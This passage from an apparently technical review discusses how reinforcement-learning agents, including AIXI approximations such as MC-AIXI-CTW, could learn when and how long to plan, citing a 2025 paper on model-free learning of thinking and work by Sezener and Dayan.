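The agent could also learn the value of thinking directly from rewards, without modeling what the search does. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) treats thinking as an action that the agent's policy can choose. If thinking longer leads to higher total rewards, the agent learns to do it more often. The paper contrasts this with an earlier system, Thinker, which takes a fixed number of thinking steps before every action and so learns how to think but not when. MC-AIXI-CTW would need this kind of learning added because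 it stores no action values between decisions.

No AIXI approximation seems to choose its own search time in any of these ways. A single search of the arXiv collection for AIXI approximations that choose their planning time or number of simulations, and for metareasoning in universal agents, returned three papers, none about AIXI, but it could have missed something. The closest link to AIXI is that Sezener and Dayan thank Marcus Hutter for feedback on their paper, but in their experiments the planner receives the true rules of the environment and doesn't have to learn them.
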